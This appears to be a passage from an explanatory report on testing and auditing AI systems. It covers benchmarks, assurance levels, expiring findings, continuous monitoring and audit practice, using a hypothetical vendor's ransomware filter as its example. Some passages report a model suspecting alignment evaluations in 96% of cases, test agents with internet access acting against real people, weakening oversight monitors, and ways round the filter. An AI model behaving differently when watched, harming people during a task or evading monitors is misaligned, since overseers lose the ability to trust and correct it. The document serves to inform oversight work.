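Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores can overstate how much useful work a model can do. Benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. A single index can also hide differences between fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led the overall index by two points but trailed Fable 5.1 by three on software engineering.

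Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch approved one benchmark in its latest reviews, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge four others.

Epoch's own test has limits too. The earlier round had only eleven tasks, all from one organisation, and Epoch had dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, which keeps the average down. A hospital might find a smaller gap between the two models, or the opposite ranking. But a buyer who treats equal index scores as evidence that two models are equally useful is taking a risk, and can reduce it by trying both on a few dozen of its own tasks.

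Models may also behave differently if they suspect they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. This is a smaller problem when testing Brackwell's filter, which only classifies text, than when testing a claim that an agent won't misuse a password it finds.

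Making tests more realistic can be dangerous. AISI gave agents internet access in a test of their hacking skills because real attackers would have it, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October it could resume most of its testing. Similar restrictions elsewhere will make some tests safer but less like real use.

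### Four levels of assurance

A tester's statement that "we found no failures" can be very weak or very strong evidence, depending on what the company let the tester see. Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are meant to show readers which it is. They go further than the accountants' distinction between limited and reasonable assurance because the upper levels address deliberate deception.

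| Level | Scope and length | Typical access | What the auditor still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, a few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | What the company says is largely true |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practices, for months | Also some of the model's internals, samples of logs, safety documents and staff interviews | The samples are representative, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
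| AAL-3, high | The whole company, over several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | The whole company, continuously | Also tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks |

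In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that auditors could already work at AAL-1, and very roughly estimated the cost at $300,000 to $600,000. They expected AAL-2, at $1 million or more, to become possible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in it. They considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but thought both might be ready during 2027 if major investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

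The test of Brackwell's filter belongs at AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other professions wouldn't call work at this level an audit. At AAL-2, the auditor would also rerun some of Brackwell's own tests and could notice if the company had published only the favorable results. But the auditor could still miss a model that Brackwell was determined to hide.

A finding can also be right about the filter but mislead readers about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an *abstraction error*. At Brackwell, for example, researchers may use an internal version of the model without the filter. A criminal may get harmless-looking pieces of code from separate conversations and assemble them. Or someone may steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run it without the filter. In that case, the result of zero failures in 3,000 trials would still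 be accurate, but the filter would give the hospital group no protection.

### When a conclusion expires

For findings to lapse automatically, as Brundage and colleagues propose, the auditor has to list the conditions behind them in advance. The list shouldn't be limited to new models, because Brackwell could keep the same model and still change the result by loosening the filter, adding a tool or sending some users' requests to a cheaper model at busy times. A list for the ransomware finding might look like this:

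| Event | What happens to the finding | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Brackwell retrains the model or replaces the filter | It lapses | Repeat the whole test |
| Brackwell lets the model run code | It no longer covers requests that use this feature | Test those requests |
| Someone publishes a working bypass | The auditor suspends it | Test the bypass and variations on it |
| Six months pass without any of these | It lapses | Test with new requests, because criminals' methods have changed |

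Reviews after the first three events are *event-triggered*. They focus effort on what has changed, but they depend on somebody noticing the event and telling the auditor. Brackwell will be the first to know about most of these events, and it has a reason to call a change minor.

Continuous monitoring relies less on the company's judgement. An auditor could draw 100 of the previous day's ransomware requests at random from the service's records and check the answers. The chance that a day's sample would contain at least one failure was about 5% before the November trick, and rose to about 85% once the trick raised the failure rate to 1.8%. However, the auditor has to find the ransomware requests among millions of others, and may overlook the well-disguised ones that the filter also missed.

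Developers commonly have a second AI model read an agent's actions and written reasoning and stop the agent before it does harm. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that, in AISI's tests of unreleased models, many of the properties these monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than expected. A monitor that worked well on last year's agent may therefore miss more of what this year's agent does, so an auditor needs to retest the monitor along with the agent.

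### How far published audits meet the conditions

Much of what researchers publish as AI auditing falls well short of established practice. For their 2026 review, Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 about auditing how the parts of an AI system work together and with their surroundings. They compared those 58 with three conditions that aerospace audits must meet.

| Condition | What Davis and colleagues found |
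|---|---|
| An independent, external auditor | Most lack one, and nearly three-quarters use an internal approach |
| A systematic process that follows a standard or certification framework | Fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification |
| System-level tests for system-level faults | Met, but only because the reviewers selected documents that look beyond the model |

More than half of the documents don't use the word "auditor" for anyone involved. The system's developers take part in about 47% of the audits, usually because they have the necessary access. Davis and colleagues conclude that the work resembles evaluation more than formal auditing.

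Even in this selected group, many documents equate a model's accuracy with the performance of the whole system. In one case, researchers claimed to audit systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, but reported only measures of the model, such as sensitivity (the share of real cancers it detects). A model could detect 95% of melanomas in a test and still do little good in a clinic where doctors photograph moles in poor light or ignore its warnings.

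These findings don't show how often commercial audits fail, because about two-thirds of the documents propose an audit method instead of applying an existing one. The reviewers also searched mainly academic databases, in November 2024. Firms that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001 follow a standard and are formally independent, but they don't supply the missing tests of whole systems.

### Why tests and compliance checks need each other

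Suppose the hospital group could see both a test of Brackwell's filter and an audit of the company's procedures. The tester finds no failures in 3,000 trials. The auditor finds that sales staff can switch the filter off for large customers without approval, and have done so for twelve. The test result is correct, but it doesn't apply to those customers, and the tester had no reason to look for them.

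The opposite can happen too. The auditor confirms that senior engineers approved every change to the filter, as Brackwell's policy requires, but the tester gets working ransomware in 40 of 3,000 attempts. The engineers have evidently been approving filters that don't work well enough. Brackwell now has a reason to change its policy, for instance by requiring a minimum test result before approval. A compliance audit alone would probably not have given it that reason.

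Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, have tried to build a single review that covers both process and outcomes. Reviewers interview people ranging from managers to those the system affects, examine data and test results, and grade the process and the outcomes against a list of good practices. Kim and colleagues tried the method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and asked six experts for their opinion of it. This gave early evidence that the method is usable and identifies problems specific to each system.

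Two trials and six interviews are a small basis, and Kim and colleagues don't claim to show that a better process leads to better outcomes. They defend checking both process and outcomes on the more modest ground that each gives "complementary but incomplete signals" about quality. That is enough to justify doing both where a failure would be serious, because the examples at Brackwell depend only on each method revealing things that the other misses, not on good procedures causing good results.

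Cost is a concern, especially for a company the size of Pellworth, but the two kinds of work needn't be equally large. An auditor can begin by checking whether the company knows which version of its system each customer uses, because an expensive test of one version would be mostly wasted if it doesn't. Once the auditor has established that the company knows, the hospital group can test the version it uses and rely on the auditor to confirm that the company tells customers when that version changes.

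A buyer or regulator who has both test results and a compliance audit still lacks a reliable failure rate for catastrophic risks. Somebody has to judge whether the developer's whole argument is good enough, as METR does when it reviews Anthropic's Risk Reports. A clean test and a clean audit can support that argument, but the reviewer also has to consider ways of failing that nobody has tested.
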